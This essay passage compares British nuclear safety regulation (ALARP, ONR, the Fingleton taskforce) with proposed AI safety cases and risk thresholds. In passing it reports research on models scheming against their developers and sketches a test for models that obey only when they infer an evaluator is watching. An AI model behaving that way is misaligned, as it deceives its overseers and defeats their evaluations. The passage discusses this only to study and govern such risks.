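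His main example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR), which Hitachi-GE wanted to sell in Britain. ONR examined it under its Generic Design Assessment, a voluntary check of a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site. As is standard in boiling water reactors, the pool for spent fuel is on the operating deck, high in the building. Some inspectors objected, citing as good practice a rule at Sizewell B that staff may not lift loads more than 30 centimetres, although Sizewell B is a different kind of reactor with a different layout.

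The inspector's alternatives included a second lifting system, major changes to the building, and ramps. One ramp would have been 230 metres long and would have required redesigning the whole site. Fingleton considers these ideas grossly disproportionate and says some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after an argument that took significant time and money.

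The outcome somewhat weakens his argument, because nobody had to build the ramp and applying the ALARP test eventually led to the result he thinks was right. *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (Grant, 2025), ONR's reply to Fingleton's earlier findings, gives other examples of flexibility. ONR found a reactor designed to French standards broadly acceptable, and it assessed the American AP1000 using a safety case based largely on documents written for the NRC. Inspectors can evidently accept unfamiliar practice, but the ABWR case suggests that persuading them can be slow, and a company deciding whether to enter the British market has to budget for that.

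Safety demands also spread to ordinary industrial hazards on nuclear sites, such as cranes, chemicals and high-voltage cables. These belong in the nuclear safety case if they could affect the reactor, but Fingleton found that operators often applied nuclear standards to them merely because of where they were.

ONR has since published a policy on the subject. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the policy emphasises that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept and is not prescribed by law. This was already true when the inspectors cited the lifting limit.

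### Why operators do more than they must

Much of the excess comes from the operators themselves. One decided against modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money. It told the Taskforce that this was partly because it thought the regulator would not like the change, but the regulator told the Taskforce that nobody had asked.

This caution can be rational, because an extra safety feature has a known price, while an argument with the regulator may last for months and still fail. Operators also worry about their reputation with inspectors. So they add the feature they guess ONR wants, their suppliers do the same, and the safety case gets longer. Fingleton says that inspectors are sometimes willing to call a proposal inadequate but not to say what would be adequate, because the law leaves that decision to the operator. He adds that some operators and regulators cope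 with the complexity by hiring consultants, who have little reason to reduce it.

During the ABWR's design assessment, Hitachi-GE added high-efficiency air filters to the exhausts from the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. Fingleton calls the change expensive and puts the gain at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. For a member of the public, that would be 0.0001 millisieverts a year.

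At a 5 per cent risk of death per sievert, the filters would reduce a neighbour's yearly risk of death by 1 in 200 million. If the plant had 1,000 neighbours and ran for 40 years, the filters would avert 0.0002 deaths. That is worth £400 at £2 million a death, and a disproportion factor of 10 would raise the most the operator had to spend to £4,000. The number of neighbours, the lifetime and the value of a death are invented, and the International Commission on Radiological Protection warns against calculating deaths from tiny doses in this way. But the invented numbers would have to be wrong by a very large factor for an expensive filter system to pass the test. Fingleton does not say whether the filters would also help in an accident, which would be a better reason to install them.

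Fingleton says that regulators will accept a sensible argument if an operator makes one. His example is the Atomic Weapons Establishment, the state-owned organisation that makes Britain's nuclear warheads. It pressed for a proportionate approach to earthquake protection in a new building, and estimated that this saved about £94 million and nine months. This is the only large saving he attributes to such an argument, so it does not show how often arguing would work.

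Nuclear engineers routinely calculate how likely an accident is and how much a safety measure would reduce the risk, but Fingleton found that they seldom compare the result with the cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) had complained in its interim report that regulators often fail to consider the cost of delay adequately. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation* suggested that ONR learn more about the costs its decisions impose and refine its guidance on gross disproportion. ONR accepted both suggestions.

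The law is unclear as well. Fingleton reports that in practice the disproportion factor is 10 for a plant at the Basic Safety Level and falls to 1 at the Basic Safety Objective. But in a Supreme Court judgment, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, and lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding.

If the factor falls to 1 when the risk is low, the rule of gross disproportion cannot have produced the most wasteful measures. At that point ALARP is an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, which would have ruled out many of them. Operators bought these measures because nobody made the comparison, or because making it looked more expensive than buying the equipment. Fingleton's evidence is therefore stronger against the way people apply ALARP than against the principle. An AI regulator that chose a different formula would have the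 same problem if developers and inspectors ignored the formula.

### How good the evidence is

The Taskforce received more than 100 responses to its first call for evidence and visited many sites. But its final report does not cite individual responses or the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly, so outsiders cannot check who measured the £94 million or what baseline they used. The government had also asked for radical reforms, which probably encouraged people to send in their worst stories.

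Some of the diagnosis has support from people with little reason to exaggerate it. Grant agreed that operators do not often challenge ONR's decisions. She also reported that in 2023 ONR had commissioned Alliance Manchester Business School to carry out an independent study of its culture. The researchers praised ONR's expertise and independence but found a "tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion". ONR published this criticism of itself, which is fairly good evidence that it is true.

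The safety engineer Bishop (2025), in *Nuclear regulations in transition*, was more cautious. He has worked on control systems for more than 30 years and was commenting on the interim report, before the case studies appeared. He thought the report made some valid points, and he had never seen an operator push back. But he had also seen the system work well, such as when a design was rejected because it let a less critical system alter the behaviour of a more critical one. He also thought it was hard to decide what is proportionate. Bishop's firm sells nuclear safety assessments, so he has an interest in the matter, but his example illustrates how an established design principle can prevent a dangerous mistake even if it seems needlessly rigid to the company that has to change its design.

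Stop Sizewell C's *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) rejected the diagnosis, arguing that nuclear regulation is already generally proportionate. The group campaigns against a new reactor, so its position is unsurprising. D&S IFCA, the public body that manages inshore fisheries off parts of Devon and the Severn estuary, accused Fingleton of relying on flawed evidence about Hinkley Point C. Its complaint concerns environmental protection and doesn't address the ALARP cases, but it is a reason to be careful with Fingleton's report, whose sources nobody can inspect.

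Fingleton's own comparisons also somewhat weaken his argument. He praises the pharmaceutical, aviation, and oil and gas industries for bringing out new products quickly under strict regulation, but Crawford treats drug approval as one of the clearest examples of a ratchet. They may both be right, since an industry can keep innovating while its approvals become slower and more expensive. But then the term "ratchet" covers regulatory growth that an industry can tolerate as well as growth that ends it.

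### Whether AI safety cases would grow in the same way

AI safety cases are too new for anyone to have watched them grow for decades, so the comparison has to be between mechanisms.

AI currently has no equivalent of the dose calculation. A developer can measure how often a model gives useful help with a dangerous task, but no accepted figure converts that rate into deaths a year, as the 5 per cent estimate does for sieverts. A regulator that adopted a numerical threshold like Buhl and colleagues' example therefore could not convert it into a maximum test score.

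Caution could enter AI safety cases through their assumptions instead. A developer might assume that the attacker is skilled, that the safeguards fail, and that a year of better tools will make the model more dangerous. Each assumption is sensible by itself, but if each exaggerates the risk by a factor of five, together they exaggerate it by a factor of 125. In its new draft, ONR suggests looking at the combined effect when a nuclear safety case contains several cautious assumptions, and reviewers of AI safety cases would do well to do the same.

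Cuts like those of 2006 are easier to imagine in AI. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". ONR insists that good practice means good enough, but "state of the art" normally means the best available, which keeps improving. Suppose every developer's safeguards block 99 per cent of dangerous requests in some test, and then one company reaches 99.9 per cent. If regulators read similar language into the rules on safeguards, all the others could fall below the standard, even though nobody has asked whether the difference prevents any harm.

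There is a good reason for AI standards to rise that did not exist for reactors in 2006, when the regulator cut its dose targets although a millisievert was no more harmful than before. A new AI model may be able to do dangerous things that its predecessor could not, so safeguards that were adequate for the old model may not be enough for the new one. Stricter demands are therefore weak evidence that AI regulation is tightening without an increase in risk. Better evidence would be demands that kept rising for models whose capabilities had stayed the same, for example if a small medical model had to pass each new test devised for the largest general-purpose ones.

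The measures in company safety frameworks could easily become regulatory expectations. In these frameworks, developers say which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Once a few leading companies have published similar measures, a smaller developer may copy them because that looks like the easiest way to satisfy a regulator. Fingleton describes reactor designers doing the same with ONR's guidance. A company with an unusual system might then have to spend months explaining why someone else's safeguard does not suit it, as Hitachi-GE did with the lifting limit.

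So far, companies can also loosen these frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A regulator that had come to rely on the pledge might have made it harder to drop. The California law requires a developer to publish its reasons for any material change, which makes loosening a framework more awkward but does not forbid it.

Suites of standard tests, or evaluations, are probably less permanent than the features of a power station. Once every model passes a test, or its answers have leaked into training data, the test is no longer informative and developers have a good technical reason to drop it. They might keep it anyway because removing a safety test looks bad. Crawford makes the same point about rules in general. But running one more test costs little compared with a 230-metre ramp, and a developer can usually change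 software late in a project more cheaply than a builder can change concrete. The expensive AI measures are more likely to be those that delay a release or make a model refuse legitimate requests.

Comparing costs with benefits would be harder for AI than for nuclear power. Nuclear engineers can estimate how much risk a measure removes, though they rarely work out whether it is worth the money. AI developers know roughly what a month's delay or another round of testing costs, but can seldom say how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Under an ALARP duty, developers and regulators would therefore have to rely on qualitative arguments, which Fingleton thinks helped safety demands grow. With a fixed risk threshold, developers would at least know when they could stop, provided the regulator did not lower it whenever the industry did well.

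AI safety cases could become long or stay short. The broader ones that Habli and colleagues want would give a reviewer more to question. But a reactor's safety case can accumulate material for decades, whereas the AI safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch would expire after about a year. A developer that has to replace its safety case so often has a strong reason to keep it short or to copy most of it from the last one. Copying would save work, but the resulting safety case would provide little information about the new model.

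### Monopoly and speed

Fingleton puts part of the blame on the structure of the nuclear industry. Much of it is close to a monopoly, so operators have little financial reason to cut costs or challenge excessive demands. AI developers, by contrast, compete to release better models sooner, and a company that wastes three months on a pointless safeguard may lose customers to one that does not. They also have the money to hire lawyers and lobbyists. Their incentive and ability to resist excessive demands are the main reason to doubt that AI safety cases would follow the nuclear pattern.

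The nuclear cases only partly support the monopoly explanation. Hitachi-GE added the filters even though it had rivals, since ONR also assessed French and American designs. Fingleton also notes that some newcomers to the British industry are afraid to push back in case it damages their reputation with the regulators. His best example of an organisation that did push back is the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which has no competitors.

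Pressure to release quickly could even encourage over-compliance. If a regulator could block a release, a developer in a hurry might accept an unnecessary two-day test to avoid a month of argument. Its rivals would then face the same test. But the developer would fight hard against a rule that delayed every model by six months. So demands for extra tests and paperwork could build up in AI while developers strongly resisted demands for long delays, regardless of which did more for safety.

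Fingleton's explanation of over-compliance mostly does not apply where no outside regulator can block a release. He thinks operators give in to regulators too easily, and he wants more tension between the two. Under the self-regulation that Buhl and colleagues discuss, the reviewers may work for an organisation that wants to release the model. They then have more reason to accept a weak argument than to ask for another filter, so they are the ones likely to give in.

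## The reply that AI has no agreed level of tolerable risk

Fingleton's charge that Hitachi-GE's air filters were disproportionate can be tested because nuclear regulators have published figures for unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk, and engineers have methods for estimating a plant's risk.

One reply to the warning from nuclear regulation is that frontier AI has no agreed level of tolerable risk. Without one, neither a critic who calls an AI rule excessive nor a company that calls its model safe enough can support the claim with numbers.

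Few writers make the reply in exactly this form. Most of the evidence for it comes from risk management specialists who want better methods for AI and are not answering Andreessen or Thierer. They have no stake in that dispute, although they have some interest in stressing how much research remains to be done.

### How nuclear engineers estimate a risk

The NRC published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), it was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, two techniques for estimating the chance of a catastrophic failure. A fault tree starts from an accident, such as core damage, and works backwards through the broken parts and human errors that could combine to cause it. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a loss of cooling water, and works forwards through the safety systems that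 might stop it.

Some invented numbers show how an event tree gives a result. Suppose that a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, that the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 1,000, and that the containment building then fails 1 time in 10. If these failures are independent, the whole sequence has a yearly probability of

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million

This matches ONR's lower marker for accidents that would kill 100 or more people, though ONR's target covers all such accidents at a site added together. The failures may also not be independent, since one earthquake could both break the pipe and disable the cooling. But an inspector who doubts the answer can see which number to question.

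Very few reactors have melted down, so engineers cannot estimate the probability of a meltdown by counting past meltdowns. Instead, they break the accident into smaller events, such as pump and valve failures, that happen often enough to count.

### What is missing for AI

No country has publicly decided how much risk from frontier AI it will accept. Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that the tolerability of risk is a social and political issue that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. Britain decided how much risk to accept from nuclear power, at least provisionally, through the Sizewell B inquiry and the Health and Safety Executive documents that followed.

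Regulators cannot derive a risk limit for AI directly from the limits for other hazards, because people do not judge risks consistently. Bloomfield and Rushby note that road deaths seem more tolerable than air or rail deaths, and that the United States tolerates gun deaths that many other societies do not. They also report a judgment that being killed by a self-driving car is 100 times less tolerable than being killed in an accident caused by a human driver. AI adds comparisons that no earlier regulator had to make, such as weighing mild distress among millions of chatbot users against pollution and injuries from one AI-controlled chemical plant.

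Engineers also need to know what system they are assessing. A nuclear designer can define the worst events the plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami or the heaviest object that might crash into the reactor building. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone could list an adequate set of such events for AI. They note that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because software is safe or unsafe only as part of a particular aircraft. Developers sell general-purpose models as components for uses that nobody has listed. Jackson and colleagues consider this the main reason nuclear methods have limited use for frontier AI.

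Data on failures is scarce too. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports. These databases may therefore collect the incidents that attracted the most attention rather than the most probable or severe ones. The nuclear method of estimating the probability of a rare accident from the rates of more common failures is also harder to apply to AI, because many of the feared catastrophes depend on the decisions of attackers, who learn and adapt.

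Testing the model does not fill the gap, because nobody understands in detail how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the remaining methods, such as random testing and red-teaming, give "very low confidence". If a developer sends a model 10,000 random requests and gets no dangerous answers, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million similar requests a year, that still allows up to about 300 dangerous answers. This limit holds only if the test requests resemble real ones, and an attacker will look for requests that the developer did not think of.

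### From a test result to a harm

Even a developer that knew the rate exactly would still have to work out how much harm follows from it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) mention research by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A training method reduced the rate of scheming in tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The paper suggests that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk, the risk left after every mitigation. But nobody can say whether that test result corresponds to a tolerable level of harm.

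Cybercrime is a slightly easier case, because people already commit it and somebody can count the losses. Ziosi and colleagues sketch a model in which criminals use AI to collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages to small firms. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year without AI, that 1 per cent succeed, and that each success costs a firm £100,000. The yearly loss is £10 million. If a new model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2 per cent, the loss becomes

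15,000 × 0.02 × £100,000 = £30 million

The model has added £20 million. A capability test could show that it writes better messages than a criminal does, but not how many criminals will use the model or whether firms will improve their defences. Both affect the answer as much as the model's skill does.

Risk specialists would call the £20 million a marginal risk, meaning the increase over some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers choose different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. The choice matters because small increases compound. If each of five successive models is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, each developer can truthfully report a small increase, but the total risk has risen by 61 per cent.

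### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI companies do have thresholds, but most are based on what a model can do rather than how much harm it is likely to cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might forbid a release that would raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than a stated amount. A capability threshold names an ability that triggers further safeguards, such as being able to guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon.

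Regulators also use thresholds for computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues think these thresholds are useful for choosing which models to examine, but that computing power is too indirect a measure of risk for deciding whether a company may release one.

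Developers prefer capability thresholds mainly because they can test for capabilities. To estimate risk, a company would also have to know how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society could defend itself. Governments hold much of that information, some of it as secret intelligence, while the companies know what their models can do and how customers use them. Companies may also want to avoid bad publicity, since a company with a risk threshold would have to publish the number of deaths it was prepared to risk.

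Capability thresholds can be too strict or too lax. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. The researchers warned that this could make thresholds too strict, because the people who would misuse a model may be unable to access it. A threshold could also be too lax if several weaker abilities, none of which triggers it, are dangerous together.

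They proposed using both. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and from this work out the capability level at which the risk would become unacceptable without further safeguards. It would rely mainly on that capability threshold in daily decisions. They thought the risk estimates were too unreliable to settle a decision alone, and that regulators had more legitimacy than companies to choose the acceptable level of risk.

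They also saw that risk thresholds could backfire. A company that commits to a threshold in advance cannot easily accept a higher risk later. But it then has a reason to produce a low risk estimate, and with so much uncertainty it could probably find a defensible argument for one.

### How much an unknown probability matters

A hypothetical example shows how much two people's spending limits can differ if they disagree about the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose an AI system might cause an event that kills 10 million people. The expected number of deaths a year is the yearly probability of the event multiplied by 10 million. The table shows the most that anyone should spend each year on a measure that would eliminate the risk, assuming a value of £2 million per death prevented and a disproportion factor of 1.

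| Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year | Spending justified a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10 | £20 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | £200 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | £2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | £20 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | £200 billion |

The answer ranges from £20 million, a small item in a large AI company's budget, to £200 billion, roughly what England spends on its health service in a year. The probability alone accounts for this 10,000-fold difference, whereas British lawyers argue about disproportion factors between 1 and 10.

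A rule that cost the industry £1 billion a year and removed the risk completely would be worth having if it averted at least 500 expected deaths a year. For that, the probability would have to be at least 1 in 20,000. Somebody who thinks it is 1 in a million will consider the rule fifty times too expensive, and somebody who thinks it is 1 in 100 will consider it a bargain, even if they agree about everything else, including the value of a life and the cost of the rule.

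Publishing a limit would not settle their dispute. If ONR's figures for accidents that kill 100 or more people applied, a risk of 1 in a million would be in the tolerable region, and a risk of 1 in 100 would be a thousand times above the unacceptable level. A limit designed for 10 million deaths would presumably be stricter. Frontier AI therefore lacks both an agreed limit and an agreed estimate of the risk. The reply's name mentions only the limit, but the table's comparison of costs with benefits requires the estimate instead. The estimate is also harder to supply, since a government could choose a limit quickly.

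The calculation also shows that some claims can be checked despite the uncertainty. A measure that removed the whole risk for £5 million a year would be worth having anywhere in the table, while one that cost £300 billion would not be at a factor of 1. The reply applies to the measures in between, which probably include most of the controversial ones.

### Borrowing a limit from another industry

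Many regulators have copied their limits from other regulators. Koessler and colleagues found that several industries limit one person's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. There is no such agreement on events that could kill many people at once. In a survey they cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

Both ends of that range come from careful European regulators. Britain's Health and Safety Commission treated 1 in a million as acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while the Swiss environment office treated 1 in a billion as unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. A risk could therefore be acceptable under the British limit at a thousand times the level that was unacceptable under the Swiss one. The limits cover different activities, so they don't quite contradict each other,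 but a government that borrowed one of them would have to explain why AI is more like that activity than the other. Buhl and colleagues' example for AI, 1 in 10 million for 1,000 deaths, is between the two.

Regulators who borrow a risk limit from another industry also have to decide what it applies to. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators set them per plant per year. An AI limit could apply to each model, each company or the whole industry. If each model were allowed a risk of 1 in a million a year, and companies ran 20 models with independent risks, the total risk would be about 1 in 50,000 a year.

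Splitting the risk into categories has a similar effect. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90. A regulator that set separate limits for AI-related biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control would also have to add them up to find the total risk it permitted.

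People may reasonably accept more risk from a technology that benefits them more, and the NRC compared nuclear power with coal when it set its safety goals in 1983. Maritime regulators went further and calculated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, using company revenues to measure the benefit, then applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific discoveries.

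### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways. The EU then made the idea more formal in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act.

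When developers of the most advanced models sign the Code, they commit to specifying what it calls systemic risk acceptance criteria, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They also commit to determining whether a model's risks are acceptable and deciding on that basis whether to develop or release it. The criteria must include risk tiers, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says must be measurable and defined in advance. The developer estimates the probability and severity of each risk and compares the estimate with the tiers.

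The Code also requires a safety margin, which Ziosi and colleagues say should allow for improvements to a model after its assessment, capabilities that tests miss, and safeguards that users get around. This caution resembles that in a nuclear safety case, and could add up in the same way if developers build it into every step.

But under the Code, a developer makes the safety argument and also chooses the criteria for judging it. The operator of a British reactor writes its own safety case too, but ONR publishes the figures inspectors use to assess it. A developer can also express its risk estimate in words, for example by calling an event "unlikely" and its impact "high". Two companies could use the same words for probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred, and nobody could tell from their documents.

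The Code calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define the phrase and that experts do not agree on what it should mean. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) similarly criticises the Code for giving too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into a working system. The AI Act's criteria for classifying risk are also often abstract, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) observes, and they leave part of the assessment to the companies that supply or use a system.

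Signing the Code is voluntary. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a company that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the Act, but a company may also try to show compliance in another way. The European Commission could take enforcement action from August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. If the Commission rejected some companies' criteria as too lax, its decisions might gradually create the public standard that the Code leaves out.

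### Where thresholds stand in late 2026

Company documents have not set that standard either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published frameworks and gave one 7 per cent on setting a risk tolerance. That framework never stated how much risk the company would accept, so the reviewers had to infer it from the capability thresholds. They recommended stating a maximum for each kind of risk, ideally as a probability and a severity.

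Companies also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. Some say they will stop development or withhold the model, while others adopt progressively stricter safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave out the safety margin. They also found little on how to combine judgments about separate risks, so it is unclear whether a model with one unacceptable risk and many small ones is unacceptable overall.

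By September 2026, thresholds were still largely qualitative or based on capabilities, according to Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts. One of the two proposals they compared for improving thresholds is to estimate risk from scenarios. Ziosi and colleagues describe work of this kind, in which researchers break an attack into steps, estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, and use test results to judge how much AI would help. The researchers then combine the steps into one estimate, and have done this for nine kinds of cyber risk.

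The other proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which the chance of each event depends on the events before it. Researchers can update the whole network after a new test result or incident. But somebody has to supply all those probabilities, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones.

Both methods descend from the fault trees and event trees of 1975. They make disagreements easier to locate, because two people can find that they disagree about one step of an attack rather than about AI in general. So far, neither method has produced a number that regulators, companies and their critics all accept.

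### Whether the reply succeeds

AI has no agreed level of tolerable risk today, but nuclear power was once in a similar position. Britain's first commercial-scale reactors started up in 1956, and HSE did not publish its thresholds for tolerable risk until 1988. For more than thirty years, ministers, inspectors and engineers had the 1949 legal test and their own criteria for deciding what was safe enough, but no agreed public standard.

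Early estimates of nuclear risk were unreliable too. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary, after reviewers concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. The methods improved, partly because engineers had more years of operation to learn from. AI researchers might improve their methods as well, although models change so quickly that data about one may not apply to the next.

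The nuclear numbers are still disputed, and ONR has proposed loosening some of them. Koessler and colleagues record complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. Hitachi-GE also fitted the filters despite having numbers. The numbers only made it possible to show later that the filters were poor value, which is a smaller benefit than the reply implies.

An AI regulator might manage without a numerical limit by relying on relevant good practice, as nuclear inspectors mostly do. But nuclear good practice rests on decades of standards. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers in other industries can derive safety requirements from well-established regulations and standards, which frontier AI does not yet have. They expect many of the quantitative methods to transfer badly, but think hazard logs and qualitative arguments could be useful immediately.

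The reply concerns catastrophic risk from frontier AI and is much weaker elsewhere. A hospital can count how often a diagnostic system misses a tumour and compare that with its doctors' results. If a rule delays the system for two years, somebody can estimate the harm from the delay and from the errors the rule prevents. Even for frontier models, a critic can show that a rule is wasteful without knowing the probability of catastrophe, for example by showing that it duplicates another rule or that a cheaper test finds the same faults.

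People draw opposite conclusions from the lack of an agreed threshold. Those who favor caution say a company should not release a model unless it can show that the model is safe enough, while those who favor regulatory restraint say a government should not impose a rule unless it can show that the rule is worth its cost. They disagree about who has the burden of proof. Under ALARP, the dutyholder has that burden, whereas Thierer places it on those who want the rule.

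Koessler and colleagues point out that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it writes the level down. Waiting for agreement therefore does not avoid the choice. Without a public threshold, companies set the tolerable level themselves, and the people who bear the risk have little say. This is a good reason to want a public decision, but it does not show whether the level should be strict or lenient.

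The lack of an agreed level of tolerable risk makes over-regulation harder to prove, but it also gives Crawford and Fingleton some support. Without a figure like ONR's lower markers, an AI regulator could always ask for another test, which may make over-regulation more likely.

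## The view that nuclear regulation is a model for AI

Many people who compare AI with nuclear power want AI regulation to copy nuclear regulation. Several of them would start by having governments set the risk limits that frontier AI lacks.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She kept only works that were mainly about AI, examined a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and made recommendations. The works fall into four categories: how governments first try to control a powerful new technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

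Most of the 43 works that Hatz reviews are about bombs, treaties and inspectors. Her account of domestic safety regulation draws on only about seven, which often discuss nuclear power alongside industries such as aviation and finance. These works recommend that developers prevent harm, build a strong safety culture and report incidents, and several recommend a single outside body to oversee developers. Hatz calls this category "quite optimistic" about adapting proven frameworks to AI, and she reports no warning in it about over-regulation. The cautionary lessons in her review come from other parts of nuclear history, such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected.

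This suggests that the warning appears mainly in commentary, such as Andreessen's manifesto and Thierer's interviews, and rarely in the research literature. But Hatz searched for phrases such as "nuclear governance", "arms control" and "nonproliferation", which a paper about the cost of reactors might not contain. The optimism may also be partly due to selection, since researchers who want a model for AI tend to choose an industry they already consider safe.

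### Khlaaf's challenge to AI companies

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf thinks AI companies invoke nuclear danger only when it suits them. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (Khlaaf, 2023) noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models, much as the NRC and ONR license nuclear sites. But he had also complained that the EU's AI Act would be "over-regulating", and said OpenAI would stop operating there if it could not comply. Khlaaf concluded that companies that make the comparison must be willing to "take the analogy to completion".

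For Khlaaf, using nuclear regulation as a model mostly means taking small faults as seriously as nuclear engineers do. Regulators examine a plant's software, hardware and even concrete, because minor failures can combine into a major one. Her example is a tiny software bug that contributed to the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. She disagrees with OpenAI's founders, who wanted an international agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave other issues to individual countries. She thinks a company that cannot prevent its present systems from discriminating, or from making cyberattacks cheaper, does not understand them well enough to prevent something worse.

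That is a good reason to treat present and future harms as related, though it doesn't show that the same controls work for both. A company could remove the bias from a hiring system without learning much about the risk of biological weapons. Applying the same rigour everywhere can also be wasteful. Fingleton found, for example, that operators had applied nuclear standards to ordinary cranes.

Khlaaf opposes the licences that Altman asked for. AI consists of ordinary hardware and software, so she expects a general licensing scheme to cover far too much and reserve basic technology for a privileged few. Andreessen has a similar fear. Khlaaf also thinks there is no scientific basis for predicting extinction from AI. She wants nuclear-grade assurance for high-risk applications, using methods that she says companies could adopt at any time.

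### Affirmative safety

Other supporters of the nuclear model do worry about extinction, and want developers to prove in advance that they are keeping the risk low. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that a regulator list the main risks and set an acceptable probability for each. A developer would then have to show that its activities stay below every limit, and could not simply point to a lack of clear evidence of danger.

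They suggest some limits as illustrations:

| Risk | Example limit |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled biological weapons | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI escaping human control | 1 in 100,000 |
| Widespread increase in discrimination | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unexpected economic shock from automation | 1 in 1,000 |

The table omits the period these probabilities cover and whether the limits apply per model or per company, so a regulator would have to settle both before anyone could comply.

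The American precedent for this is somewhat weaker than its advocates imply. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an earlier version of the proposal, claims that a reactor must have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of increasing cancer risks for nearby residents. The NRC's figure means that a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the cancer risk those residents already face. If 2 in every 1,000 residents die of cancer each year, the plant may add 2 deaths per million a year. The later paper describes the percentage correctly in a footnote. But the NRC adopted the figure as a policy goal, and operators do not have to prove that a plant meets it to get a licence. A British safety case is closer to what Wasil and colleagues want.

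Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence from a model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training. One of their proposed tests shows why behaviour alone might not be enough. Suppose a developer has 100 models, and an unknown number of them follow instructions only when they infer that an evaluator is watching. The testers choose questions that all 100 answer identically, so the developer can pass only by examining the models' internals to find the deceptive ones. Wasil and colleagues admit that research into model internals had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that formal guarantees for frontier models were rare.

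Some of the evidence would be about the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams to nuclear plants to watch procedures, interview staff and examine past decisions to judge whether managers put safety first. This might be the easiest nuclear practice to apply to AI, because a team can find out whether a developer's managers ignore warnings without knowing how its model works. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports affirmative safety too, but points out that governments would need enough expertise to check developers' claims.

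### Russell's one in 100 million

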